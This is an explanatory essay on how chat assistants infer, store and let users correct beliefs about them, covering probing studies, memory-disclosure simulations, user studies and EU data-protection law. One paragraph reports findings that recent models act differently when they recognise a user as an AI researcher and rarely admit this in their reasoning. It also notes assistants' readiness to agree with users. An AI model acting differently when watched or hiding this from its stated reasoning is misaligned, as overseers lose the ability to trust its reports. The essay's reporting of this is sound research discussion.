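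A dashboard beside the chat showed the current reading for each attribute. Users could also "pin" an attribute, for example by setting gender to male, and the software pushed the model's internal state in that direction while the model wrote a new reply. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights. With socioeconomic status pinned to low, it said that no direct flights existed.

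Nineteen people tried the system. After six turns, its readings for age, gender and education matched what they had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, though with eight men and eleven women this gap is only a rough estimate. One man who hadn't mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The dashboard apparently reported the chatbot's model of him accurately, as a display of a user model should, even though that model was wrong.

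It is less certain that the probes found a user model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the text of the same conversations. It was correct 92% to 98% of the time, almost as often as TalkTuner's reading probes (94% to 98%). The role-played users were supposed to reveal their attributes, so a probe could score well by detecting giveaway words that the model had processed without inferring anything about the user. Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

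TalkTuner's pins are better evidence, because the replies changed while the user's words stayed the same. Given a pair of replies, GPT-4 could match each one to the setting that produced it for at least 93% of the test questions. Still, a model might respond to an imposed change that would never arise in an ordinary chat. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, analysed this question directly in several open models and concluded that the user model causally affects the replies.

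Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, moved from role play to real chats. They asked three newer open models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation and treated the answers as the model's beliefs. Then they trained a representation of 128 numbers that let them read and change those beliefs.

For comparison, they trained probes on messages that begin with an obvious cue, following *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025). These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Part of the drop may come from the change of target, since the probes were trained to detect what a user declared and the second test compared their output with the model's own answers. Even so, a dashboard trained on such clear examples may be misleading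 in everyday use.

Holmov and colleagues could also change the models' beliefs, but editing one belief could change others. In Llama-3.1, their edits changed the answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time. They also changed answers about the other twelve attributes 37% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. A woman who corrected the model's belief about her gender could therefore alter its guess about her income, and nothing would show her that this had happened.

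They also found that each model had a sort of default user. The average of the representations decoded as a middle-income, apolitical European man with benign intentions, but the models were confident only about the intentions. Holmov and colleagues think the mix of conversations probably shaped this result. If it holds more widely, an assistant with no information about a woman may start by treating her as a man.

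A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal what it has inferred about a user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and other recent models can behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, for example by reporting less confidence about their own behaviour. The models rarely acknowledged this in their reasoning. Methods such as TalkTuner's require access to a model's internal state, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have but their users don't.

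### What a correction has to change

| | Stated memory | Stored inference | Unwritten belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | A particular message, if the software keeps the link | One or more facts, plus general knowledge that appears in no message | The conversation and the model's training, with no separate record |
| Typical errors | Losing the context, such as a joke or a condition | Drawing a false conclusion from true facts | Reading too much into style or a stereotype, or falling back on a default |
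| Ageing | Becomes false when the person's life changes | May have been false from the start, and can outlast the facts behind it | Can shift during a chat and ends with it, but similar cues may produce it again |
| Sensitivity | The user disclosed it, though perhaps not for keeping | Can reveal something the user chose not to say | Can be just as revealing, and the user can't see it |
| Correction | Replace the old fact | Reject the conclusion and stop the same facts from producing it again | State the truth in the chat, or change the internal state |

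Sensitive information is harder to control when it is inferred, because each fact behind the inference may be harmless on its own. A man might ask for low-salt recipes, then for gentle exercise, then whether he can take his tablets on a plane. A filter that checks each message for health conditions might let all three through, but the assistant could still conclude that he has heart trouble, so the filter would have to check conclusions too.

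Stated memories and inferred profiles differ even more in how they are corrected. If the woman really did give up meat and has gone back to it, she only has to tell the assistant "I eat meat again." If the assistant inferred her diet from the lentil recipes, deleting the entry may not be enough, because it could draw the same conclusion again from her old chats. A record that she said the inference was wrong would give the assistant a reason to reject it next time.

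If the belief is unwritten, she has no entry to edit. She can tell the chatbot that she eats meat, but this only adds a sentence to the conversation, and the model may not give it enough weight. TalkTuner's pins act on the belief more directly, but only while they are switched on. For a correction to last into the next conversation, the assistant would have to store it as a new fact about her.

### How a guess becomes a record

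This last difficulty is central to *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, in which Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied how an assistant's use of memory affects what people later tell it. In their simulations, one language model played 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a United States census survey. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant. The assistant's software summarised every session in both versions of the experiment, but the assistant could consult the summaries while chatting in only one version. Every few sessions, a model tried to infer the user's attributes from the summaries so far.

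Access to memory made the replies more helpful and more consistent with earlier chats. By the later sessions, it also let the model infer more attributes correctly. At first, the model sometimes inferred fewer correctly, because users with a well-informed assistant had shorter conversations and said less.

The timing of the extra disclosures suggests that the assistant prompted them by bringing up earlier sessions, which it did in 38% of its replies. In their opening messages, before the assistant had replied, users gave away an exact attribute value about equally often with and without memory (21.2% and 20.5% of messages). In later messages, they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and the assistant takes this for granted in a later session. The user goes along with it and adds a detail, which also enters the record.

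Kaneko and colleagues tested this explanation by removing such mentions from the assistant's replies. Later disclosures fell about twice as much as they would have if each mention had affected only the user's next message, so each mention apparently made further mentions more likely.

Wrong guesses can enter the record the same way. Simulated users mostly did not object to the assistant's assumptions, and the summaries sometimes recorded these as facts about the user, despite an instruction to include only what the user had said. Few of the values the assistant carried forward were wrong, but the wrong ones often stayed. An assistant can therefore store an inference as a stated memory when the user simply did not object to it.

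Users who object to a personal detail can seldom correct it without revealing the right one. Refusing to discuss it doesn't help much either. In runs where Kaneko and colleagues had told the users not to state their attributes, those without health insurance were more likely to decline to talk about insurance. After a refusal, the model leaned towards inferring that the user was uninsured, which was right for some users and wrong for others.

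These people were simulated, and real people may object sooner. In a pilot with eight human participants, the model inferred more new attributes about each of them when memory was on, even though they had been told not to state any. This result agrees with the simulations, but the pilot was far too small to show how large the effect would be among ordinary users.

The most effective remedy that Kaneko and colleagues tried was a short instruction to the assistant not to state a user's attributes, take them for granted or ask for confirmation unless the user raised them. This reduced the amount that the model could infer to about the level without memory, and the replies kept most of their improvement. Anonymising users' messages, as Dash and colleagues' rewording tool tries to do, removed nearly all the gain in consistency with earlier chats.

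However, an assistant that followed the instruction loosely might stop mentioning a wrong guess but keep acting on it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" has the same possible drawback.

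## When a person disputes an inference, whose view should stand?

People object to accurate inferences as well as wrong ones. If a man finds "worries about money" in his profile and he has plenty of money, he can ask for a correction. If the line is true but he never meant anyone to work it out, a correction won't help, so he wants it deleted or at least kept from advertisers.

### What people dislike about inferences

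Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences about themselves and asked for their reactions. A research tool had drawn the inferences from the users' exported chats, so they show what a language model could conclude from such chats, not what ChatGPT had stored. Each participant picked one inference in each of six categories, such as goals and relationships, and the tool added the most sensitive of the remaining inferences in each category. Participants rated 215 inferences in total.

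Most of the 18 participants were more curious than distressed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group averaged 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". One participant said the tool was almost like a journal. Still, 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants rated 166 of the inferences (77%) as accurate and another 22 as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted a description of a job they were applying for into ChatGPT, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another found that the tool had inferred a lasting habit from a one-off request, and wanted to reply, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

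But 15 inferences made participants uncomfortable even though they were accurate. One concerned legal records related to a participant's gender identity, and others exposed a participant's unpublished research. Better software would reduce the 22, but it might well make more accurate inferences that cause discomfort.

People also disliked being surprised. Inferences they found both intrusive and surprising got an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. Many objected less to the tool's conclusions than to not knowing how it had reached them. The tool could show them the messages behind each inference, which they used to judge whether it had misread something or made something up.

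Unexpected use caused trouble too. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a class called "acting for business", and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Participants generally resisted inferences drawn from material that they had supplied only to get a task done. They also cared who would use the result. Their average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on their behalf. (Each question paired a recipient with one use, so the ratings can't show which of the two mattered more.)

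Participants wanted to correct false inferences but often preferred to restrict accurate ones. They thought some should expire once a task was over.

These figures don't show how often assistants draw unwelcome inferences, because the tool chose half the sample for being sensitive and the 18 participants knew AI unusually well. "Accurate" means only that the participant agreed with the inference. Agreement is good evidence for an inference about someone's hobbies, but weaker evidence for one about how well they persevere under strain.

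### Thirty seconds with an advertising profile

Advertising profiles are a useful comparison, although many people don't know that they can view theirs. For Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users visited their Ad Preferences pages, and 74% had not known that Facebook listed their interests there. For *What do they know about me?* (2015), Rao, Schaub and Sadeh interviewed eight graduate students in science and engineering, and only one knew that companies offered such pages.

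How accurate people find their profiles depends a lot on the question they are asked. In Pew's survey, 59% of users said their list reflected their interests, 27% said it did not, and about one in ten had no list to judge. In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023), 65 of 133 people called their Google interests moderately or extremely accurate, and only three chose "not at all".

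Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Quantity vs. Quality*, asked about individual entries and got a less favorable result. They showed 220 people in the United States and Pakistan a random sample of 20 interests from their Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of them.

These results are compatible. Someone can have a mild interest in cricket, and a list can look right as a whole even if the person hardly cares about most of it. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, Facebook's profiles averaged 524 interests each. Nobody can carefully judge a list that long as a whole, so people probably judge it by the few entries they notice.

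In the study by Rao and colleagues, all eight interviewees found errors. So did 23 of the 51 survey respondents who described their own profiles, while only three said that theirs were accurate. (The abstract mentions "as much as 80% inaccuracy", but this appears to come from one respondent's remark about one profile.)

Many of these people were pleased. One interviewee wasn't concerned by a profile that wrongly listed an income above $350,000 and an American Express card, but then saw a correct entry about over-the-counter medicine and said, "Now I am scared." Most survey respondents with wrong or empty profiles also felt relieved, because they took this as a sign that companies knew less about them than they had feared.

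Pew found the opposite pattern. Among users who considered their list inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it, compared with 48% of those who considered it accurate. The two studies used different questions, and someone who already dislikes profiling may be more likely to call a profile wrong. But Pew's sample is far larger and more representative, so relief is probably not the usual reaction.

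Still, the relieved people show the risk of treating an uncorrected entry on a memory page as confirmed. Only one survey respondent reported correcting errors, and two deleted entries that were right. Two interviewees said that corrections would help companies track them. An assistant's users have more reason to correct mistakes, because a false belief makes the answers they get worse, but leaving an entry uncorrected is still poor evidence that they agree with it.

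### Personalisation with few guesses

People may mind an unexpected inference more than they mind personalisation itself. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, another's received a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality, and a control group's received neither.

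Participants rated both personalised chatbots as considerably more personal, but personalisation had little effect on most measures. It didn't significantly increase how close participants felt to the chatbot, how creepy they found it or how much they regretted sharing information. A caption in the paper suggests that the questionnaire version may increase regret and the memory version may reduce creepiness, but neither difference was statistically significant. Over the five days, all the groups grew to find the chatbot more useful and competent.

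Memory may have affected what personal information people disclosed. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, although participants did not report more intimate conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The chatbot had instructions to use the information it received and not to speculate further about the person. No participant found a conclusion about themselves that they had never expressed, such as one about their marriage. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about stated memories and very little about inferred profiles.

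### What people know best about themselves

When someone disputes an inference, their word should settle some matters but not others. A woman is the authority on her name and nearly as good an authority on her diet, partly because she decides what a label like "vegetarian" means. If she eats fish twice a year and calls herself vegetarian, a system could mention the fish, but it should base restaurant suggestions on her description.

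Skill is different, because a test can show that she is wrong. The same is true of habits, up to a point. A phone may count her hours on social media better than she can, but the record may include someone else's behaviour, so even an exact count can lead to a false conclusion about her. Rao and colleagues give the examples of lending a loyalty card to another shopper, browsing from a friend's account and buying things for an employer.

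Mood is harder than any of these. She has access to her own feelings that nobody else has, but people sometimes insist they aren't angry when everyone around them can see that they are. A system that reads only her typing has no way to settle the question.

Evidence from teaching systems gives reasons both to trust people's corrections and to be cautious about them. Bull (2016), in *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models*, describes a study in which a system deliberately put errors into students' models and let the students edit them. The models became more accurate, so the students could recognise at least some of the system's errors about their knowledge. In another study, 110 children aged 10 to 12 tended to raise their recorded level of knowledge rather than lower it, which suggests that people can overrate themselves even when they are good at spotting errors.

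### Arguing with a tutor

Designers of open learner models had to deal with this question early, because their systems made claims about the skills of people who had their own opinions. Bull and Pain (1995) let the student argue on equal terms with their language-teaching program, Mr Collins, which they describe in *Did I Say What I Think I Said*.

A student using Mr Collins gave a confidence rating along with each answer. The program separately inferred how well the student understood that type of sentence. If the two measures disagreed, the program opened a discussion, and the student could open one at any time. Either side could challenge a belief, offer evidence, ask for an explanation or suggest a compromise. The student chose evidence from a menu with options such as "I have forgotten" and "I have read". If the discussion didn't settle the disagreement, the program kept both measures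 and continued to show them to the student.

Keeping both views also made sense for teaching, because a student who is confident and wrong needs different help from one who is wrong and knows it, and a single averaged score would hide the difference. Bull reports that in a trial with nine people, students challenged the model when they disagreed with it, and most liked the program challenging them when they tried to change the model.

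Dimitrova (2003) developed the idea into a fuller kind of argument in *STyLE-OLM*. Students made statements by connecting concepts in a diagram and choosing an opening such as "I think". One exchange concerned the money market, where people trade short-term debt, and the capital market, where they trade longer-term investments. The system's model of the student recorded that he often confused the two.

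The system began by asking whether the money market operates with short-term investments, and he agreed that it does. It then asked what the capital market operates with. He wrongly answered short-term investments, so the system asked for his reason. He replied that the capital market operates with treasury bills, and that treasury bills are short-term investments.

The system registered a possible misconception and asked the learner to justify that reason too. Instead of answering, he opened his learner model and found the belief marked as wrong. He didn't know which half was wrong, so he checked them one at a time. He asked whether treasury bills were short-term investments, and the system confirmed that they were. He then asked whether the capital market operated with treasury bills, and the system replied that it did not know this to be true. He withdrew his original claim, the system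 deleted the belief, and the possible misconception never entered his model.

The exchange worked because the system showed him exactly which belief it disputed, and he could examine his own reasoning until he found the mistake. The system was right that he believed the capital market operates with short-term investments, and during the argument he stopped believing it. That is a success in a finance lesson. But arguing would be an odd way to settle what someone eats, because it can't make the system's false belief about their diet true.

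It also depended on the system having a reliable store of facts about finance. If that store had been wrong about treasury bills, the student might have withdrawn a correct belief.

If neither side gives way, argument alone doesn't settle whose view stands. *Negotiated Learner Models for Today*, by Bull and Vatrapu, describes how other systems handled this. xOLM let the student's challenge succeed. EER-Tutor, which taught database design, gave a student who challenged the model another question and updated the model according to the answer. In EI-OSM, the teacher decided any dispute with a student that remained unresolved.

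*CALMsystem* (2008) reports a trial in which negotiating with a chatbot reduced the number of disagreements between users and the learner model. The drop could mean that users simply gave in, but their self-assessments also became more accurate, which suggests that at least some of the agreement came from users judging their own knowledge better.

Most of these evaluations were small, and STyLE-OLM's involved only seven people. They show that people are willing to dispute a system's model of them and can do so sensibly, but not whether the person or the system should have the final say outside a classroom.

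### Four policies and three disputes

A designer has roughly four options: let the user's view override the system's, let the system's override the user's, keep both, or have the user and the system argue over the evidence. The best choice depends on who is in a position to know and who suffers if the stored belief is wrong.

The table applies each policy to three disputes. In the first, a visiting friend led an assistant to infer that the woman was vegetarian, but she says she eats meat. In the second, an assistant inferred from a man's mistakes that his Spanish is elementary, but he says it is advanced. In the third, questions about low-salt recipes, gentle exercise and flying with tablets led an assistant to infer that the man who asked them had heart trouble, but he says he is healthy.

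| Policy | Diet | Language level | Suspected health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user overrides | Steakhouses return to her list | Lessons may be too hard, but he will soon notice | The entry goes, whether or not it was right |
| The system overrides | She keeps getting vegetarian restaurants | Lessons suit him if the system's evidence is good | A guess outranks him without anyone having examined him |
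| Both views are kept | The restaurant search still needs a rule for choosing one | A teacher can see both his confidence and his mistakes | The suspicion stays on record beside his denial |
| The evidence is argued over | She has to explain about her friend | He can take a short test | He may have to reveal medical details to clear himself |

The woman's word should settle the dispute about her diet, and she shouldn't have to argue for it. She knows what she eats, and if she is wrong, the mistake affects only her own meals. If the system later gets strong evidence that she has stopped eating meat, it can ask her, but it shouldn't quietly reverse her correction.

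For the man learning Spanish, whose view should stand depends largely on how the stored level will be used. If he only wants conversation practice, he can choose advanced lessons and see whether they suit him. If an employer will rely on the level, neither his word nor the assistant's guess is enough. The mistakes behind that guess may come from careless typing, or from homework that his daughter wrote and he pasted in. A proper test would be better than either view. Until he takes one, the system can truthfully record that he asked for advanced lessons and that his messages contain mistakes with the past tense. That would tell a teacher more than averaging the two views into something like "intermediate".

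The suspected heart condition is the hardest case because the man could have heart trouble without knowing it, as many people do. But the assistant based its inference on only three ordinary requests, and he may have made all of them for his wife. If so, requiring evidence for a correction would force him to disclose her illness. Keeping both views is hardly better, since anyone who reads "denies heart trouble" in his record can infer what the system suspected.

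He should therefore be able to remove the belief without proving it false. A broad rule against drawing conclusions about his health would also serve him better than an entry saying that his heart is fine, because the rule doesn't mention his heart. The assistant doesn't need to keep the suspicion in a permanent profile to help save his life. If he writes that he has chest pain, it can urge him to call an ambulance based on that message alone.

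Chat assistants are often too ready to agree with their users, which is a separate problem for negotiation. If an assistant abandons its view whenever someone pushes back, negotiation has the same result as letting the user override it, but takes longer. If it argues well for a false belief, some people may give in.

### What European law lets people correct

The GDPR doesn't adopt any one of these policies. People can get a copy of their personal data under Article 15 and have inaccurate data corrected under Article 16. Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, for example if they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. Under Article 18, they can make an organisation stop using disputed data for most purposes while it checks whether the data is accurate.

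The GDPR's right to rectification is weaker than a user override, because it applies only if the data is inaccurate, and a regulator or court may have to decide whether it is. Article 16 also lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement, which in practice comes close to keeping both the inference and the person's account.

These rights apply only to personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union has given two rather different answers on whether conclusions about a person count as personal data. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. One of its reasons was that an applicant can check facts for accuracy and have them corrected, but can't do the same with a legal analysis.

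The Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). A trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script, and the Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It said that personal data can include opinions and assessments if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. On this test, "user is vegetarian" is almost certainly personal data, even if the assistant inferred it.

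But the judgment limits what people can correct. Nowak could not use the right to rectification to replace wrong answers with right ones, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and an exam script is supposed to show what the candidate knew on the day. He could have asked for a correction if someone had mixed up the scripts, or if the comments did not properly record the examiner's assessment.

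An AI company might argue by analogy that "probably vegetarian" is an accurate record of what its software concluded. The woman could fairly reply that the assistant keeps that line to choose restaurants, and for this purpose it is wrong. She would find it much harder to dispute "tends to be impatient", because nobody can readily show that it is false.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the law gives people less control over inferences than over other personal data. They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but still used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to justify why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data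 and methods are reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

The proposal would help the man with the low-salt recipes more than rectification would. He could object that recipe requests are not an acceptable basis for a medical conclusion, without having to show that his heart is healthy. It would do little for the woman, because a list of restaurants is neither an important decision nor a threat to her reputation.

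The GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive data may also help him already. In 2022, the Court held that this protection can cover information that reveals something like sexual orientation only indirectly. The same reasoning probably covers a guess about his heart, in which case the company would need his explicit consent or another narrow exception.

Two judgments in early 2025 helped people who dispute a conclusion, although neither created a right to reasonable inferences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. This right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not apply to most of what a chat assistant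 does with its memories.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. This could make it harder for people to see their profile when they mainly want to contest a decision, which is often when an inference matters most.

*Deldits*, the other judgment from early 2025, dealt with how much proof a person must provide. A refugee in Hungary who identified as a man asked the authorities to correct an asylum register that listed him as female. They refused because he had not shown that he had undergone surgery. The Court held that the authorities could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry was inaccurate, but could not demand proof of surgery. By the same reasoning, a company could ask for some evidence before it corrects a fact, but only as much as the fact reasonably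 requires. If the fact is what a woman eats, her own word is probably the best evidence.

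## Do people who can view and correct the model understand the system better?

A right to correct an entry is of little use to someone who doesn't know that the entry exists or what it does. Kay argued for scrutable models partly because people should be able to understand complex systems, and it seems reasonable to expect that seeing and changing a user model would help. But few researchers have tested this, and those who measured understanding most carefully studied systems much simpler than a chat assistant.

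### What there is to understand

Eiband and colleagues explain that people build their mental model of a system from earlier experience and assumptions, so it may be only partly right. An accurate mental model of a system with a user model would include what the system stores, how that affects its replies and what an edit would change.

The woman who keeps getting vegetarian restaurants may know that the assistant has an entry calling her vegetarian but think that it matters only when she asks for recipes. Or she may know that the entry narrows her restaurant searches and delete it, without foreseeing that the assistant could form it again from her old chats. In either case, she could not answer "What would the system do if I did Y?", one of the questions that Eiband and colleagues list under scrutability.

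Researchers can test each kind of knowledge separately. To test what she knows about storage, they could show her a mixed list of statements about herself and ask which ones the assistant holds. If $h$ is the share of stored items she recognises and $f$ is the share of unstored items she wrongly thinks it holds, a simple score is

$$S = h - f$$

Subtracting $f$ matters because someone who believes that the assistant remembers everything will correctly identify every stored item, but will also wrongly identify every other item as stored, and so scores zero. Someone who believes that it remembers nothing also scores zero.

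To test whether a user understands how an entry in her model affects recommendations, researchers could show her two lists of restaurants, one produced with the entry and one without, and ask her which is which. They would need several lists of each kind to allow for chance variation. To test whether she understands edits, they could ask her to write down what will change before she makes a correction, then compare her prediction with the result.

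Asking people whether they feel they understand is much easier, and many studies do this, but an empty explanation can be satisfying. Eiband (2019), in *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems*, reports that explanations containing no information can build trust in a system much as real ones do. The woman couldn't learn which belief to correct from "We chose these restaurants because they match your profile", yet she might feel that someone had explained the list to her. Trust differs somewhat from a feeling of understanding, but a reassuring sentence could easily raise both.

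Self-ratings are still useful alongside a test, because together they can identify people who are confident but wrong. Self-ratings alone can't distinguish a display that helps people understand the system from one that only reassures them.

### Fred's Unix course

The evaluation of Tutor3, the teaching system that marked added text in green and omitted text in red, used tasks with right answers. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes five participants: two adults with basic computer skills, two third-year computer science students and a secondary school pupil. All five played Fred, an invented student who wanted to learn Unix rather than revise it and had no interest in its history. Because everyone used the same profile, the designers knew what each page should contain. Participants thought aloud while filling in a worksheet that tested each issue with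 three subtasks, which made it easier to tell understanding from a lucky guess.

All five participants understood that Fred's answers to the profile questions controlled the adaptation. They were less sure that they could control it themselves, even though they had just filled in a page with a message at the top explaining that they could change the profile at any time. One believed that Fred would have no influence over the adaptation, another thought he might but didn't know how, and a third did not realise at first that he could change his answers later.

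Participants next had to find out what Tutor3 had adapted. Three needed help to find the link to the explanation, one found it unaided, and another saw the explanation only because a browser fault opened it. People mostly understood the colours in the explanation, although one of the adults wondered why the ordinary text wasn't green as well.

Participants then had to predict how the sentence beginning "By the end of this course you will have" would read if Fred switched his goal from learning to revising. The coloured page contained the answer, so nobody needed to guess. The only two people who had trouble were the computer science students. One hadn't yet discovered the coloured page and couldn't work out the sentence. The other had already shown that they understood the page, but didn't think to use it for the prediction. So someone can understand an explanation of the current result without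 seeing what it implies about a different one.

The student who had missed the coloured page provides an accidental comparison. This student first looked for adaptations by changing Fred's answer and checking the lesson for differences, which revealed the text that Tutor3 had added but not the text it had left out. After finding the coloured page, the student understood both. This is consistent with the display helping, but it is only one student, who had also spent longer with the system by then.

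Four of the five participants managed to change the profile. The fifth never worked out how to open it and spent 50 minutes on the worksheet, compared with 20 to 31 for the others.

The designers concluded that people could understand the adaptation once they reached the explanation, and that a short tutorial might help them reach it. That's fair, but every participant had a version with explanations, so the evaluation can't show how much the explanations improved understanding. The test was also very easy, because Fred's profile had only eight answers and no inferences, and none of the participants had to recognise a belief about themselves.

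### Explanations with and without extra controls

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had 62 people use a prototype music recommender that built personalised radio stations and responded to feedback. Everyone had the same controls and learned how to operate them, but only one of the two groups also learned how the recommender chose songs. The researchers assessed people's mental models by asking them how the recommender worked.

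The group that had received the explanation understood the recommender better at the start and still did after five days of use, so the other group did not catch up by using the controls alone. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that people will learn how a system works by adjusting it. It is less clear how far this applies to a memory page, because the participants learned from a tutorial given by researchers, and a page listing "likes jazz" would not have taught them how the recommender compared songs.

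*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) compared two versions of a program that sorted messages into topics, using 77 participants. In the ordinary version, people could correct the program only by telling it which topic a message belonged to. The other version showed which words had led to each decision and let people change how much those words counted. People who used this version scored 52% higher on understanding the program.

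That is a large improvement, but the better version combined an explanation with more precise editing, so people may have learned from reading the word weights, from changing them and watching the results, or from both. If reading is enough, a company could improve people's understanding of an assistant with a read-only display, but if people learn mainly by making changes and seeing the results, it would need to let them edit individual beliefs and show the effect immediately.

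The program also had an advantage over a chat assistant because its reasoning consisted of weighted words. It could show those weights accurately and recalculate its decisions when someone changed them. No list that short fully explains how a language model uses a memory.

### Understanding yourself or understanding the tutor

In *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* (2007), Mitrovic and Martin reported research on open learner models that varied whether students could see the model. The students used SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, and some could see a simple summary of the tutor's estimate of what they knew. Overall, these students did not score significantly higher on a test afterwards. Among the less able students, however, those who could see their models did better than those who couldn't. The more able students who had access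 gave up on fewer problems.

These results support showing students their models, especially since the display was very simple. But a student can learn from it that she is weak on a topic without learning how the tutor reached that conclusion or how it will pick her next exercise. The same limit applies to the trial of the negotiating chatbot, CALMsystem, in which users' self-assessments became more accurate. Both studies are mainly about how well people know their own abilities, rather than how well they understand the software.

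Users of a chat assistant rarely lack knowledge about themselves. The woman already knows that she eats meat, but she needs to learn that the assistant believes she doesn't.

### What users think assistants remember

People come to assistants with very different ideas about memory. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory, and found four mental models.

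Some people thought memory lasted only for one conversation. One participant said it existed "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". People who believe this might open a new chat when the assistant keeps following a bad instruction, expecting the new chat to start without it.

Others thought the assistant remembered their conversations by training the model on them, and one worried that this happened from the beginning.

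A third group thought of memory as an active process. Their accounts included software adding earlier text to each new question and a model writing its own summary. The most detailed came from a software engineer, who imagined the assistant analysing a conversation, extracting the points it needed and storing them in a separate "memory".

Many people said they didn't know how memory worked. One was unsure whether the feature existed, and even a participant who did AI research had never used it.

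The software engineer's account closely matches how ChatGPT's original saved list worked. The belief about training is mistaken because training is a separate process from memory, but the worry has some basis, since OpenAI does train models on some people's chats. The belief that nothing survives a conversation is correct for an assistant without memory. Several participants also used other assistants, so some may have applied an idea that was correct for one product to another where it was wrong.

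These mistakes could keep people from using a memory page for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat may keep starting new chats to get rid of bad answers that an old memory entry is causing. Someone who thinks the model has absorbed her conversation may know about the page but see no point in deleting anything from it.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people held each belief, and their sample of 18 young adults, many of them engineers and designers, is too small to estimate how common each belief is. They also didn't compare people who had viewed the memories stored about them with people who hadn't. The interviews therefore show what kinds of misunderstanding a display would have to correct, but not whether any display does so.

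*AI Never Forgets* (Liao and Cho, 2026) reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users that revealed nearly the opposite of the belief that memory ends with the chat. Participants said that ChatGPT's memory, unlike human memory, seemed unforgetting, detailed, accurate and unemotional. ChatGPT can retain details that a friend would forget, but it also paraphrases what people tell it, merges entries and sometimes saves a guess, so calling its memory accurate is an overstatement. A person who expects perfect recall may not think to check whether an entry is wrong.

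### Fifteen people and a memory gate

Xu, Ding and colleagues tested a different way of controlling memory. For Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, the starting point was a survey of 146 people in the United States who had told an AI something and later wished it would forget. Many hadn't known whether a remark had entered memory, and some remained unsure after trying to remove it. (Everyone in the survey had wanted an AI to forget something, so these answers can't show how common such confusion is.)

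From the 179 incidents these people described, the researchers drew up 15 categories of information, including health, family, romantic relationships and negative views of oneself. They then built FENCE, a chat application in which people choose categories to keep out of memory. A small language model checks their messages. If a message falls into a chosen category, FENCE excludes the whole conversation from memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. A banner above the message box shows the category and what will happen to the conversation.

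In the evaluation, 15 people tried FENCE and a version with ordinary memory controls, in varying order. Both came with 12 saved memories and eight old chats to make them feel like accounts already in use. Participants sent a prepared message about a sensitive situation, similar to one they had described earlier, and then imagined that they didn't want the assistant to keep the information. They could do whatever they thought appropriate.

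Twelve of the 15 rated FENCE's memory behaviour easier to interpret. The median rating rose from 3.5 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, and the biggest improvement was in whether people felt they could understand why the system had or hadn't saved something. Ratings for trust and usability also rose significantly. Reported mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

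Both versions had the same page for viewing and editing memories, so this result isn't evidence that seeing and correcting memories improves understanding. FENCE added standing rules, a set-up screen that explained how it treated different conversations, and the banner. The study therefore compares setting rules in advance with editing memories afterwards.

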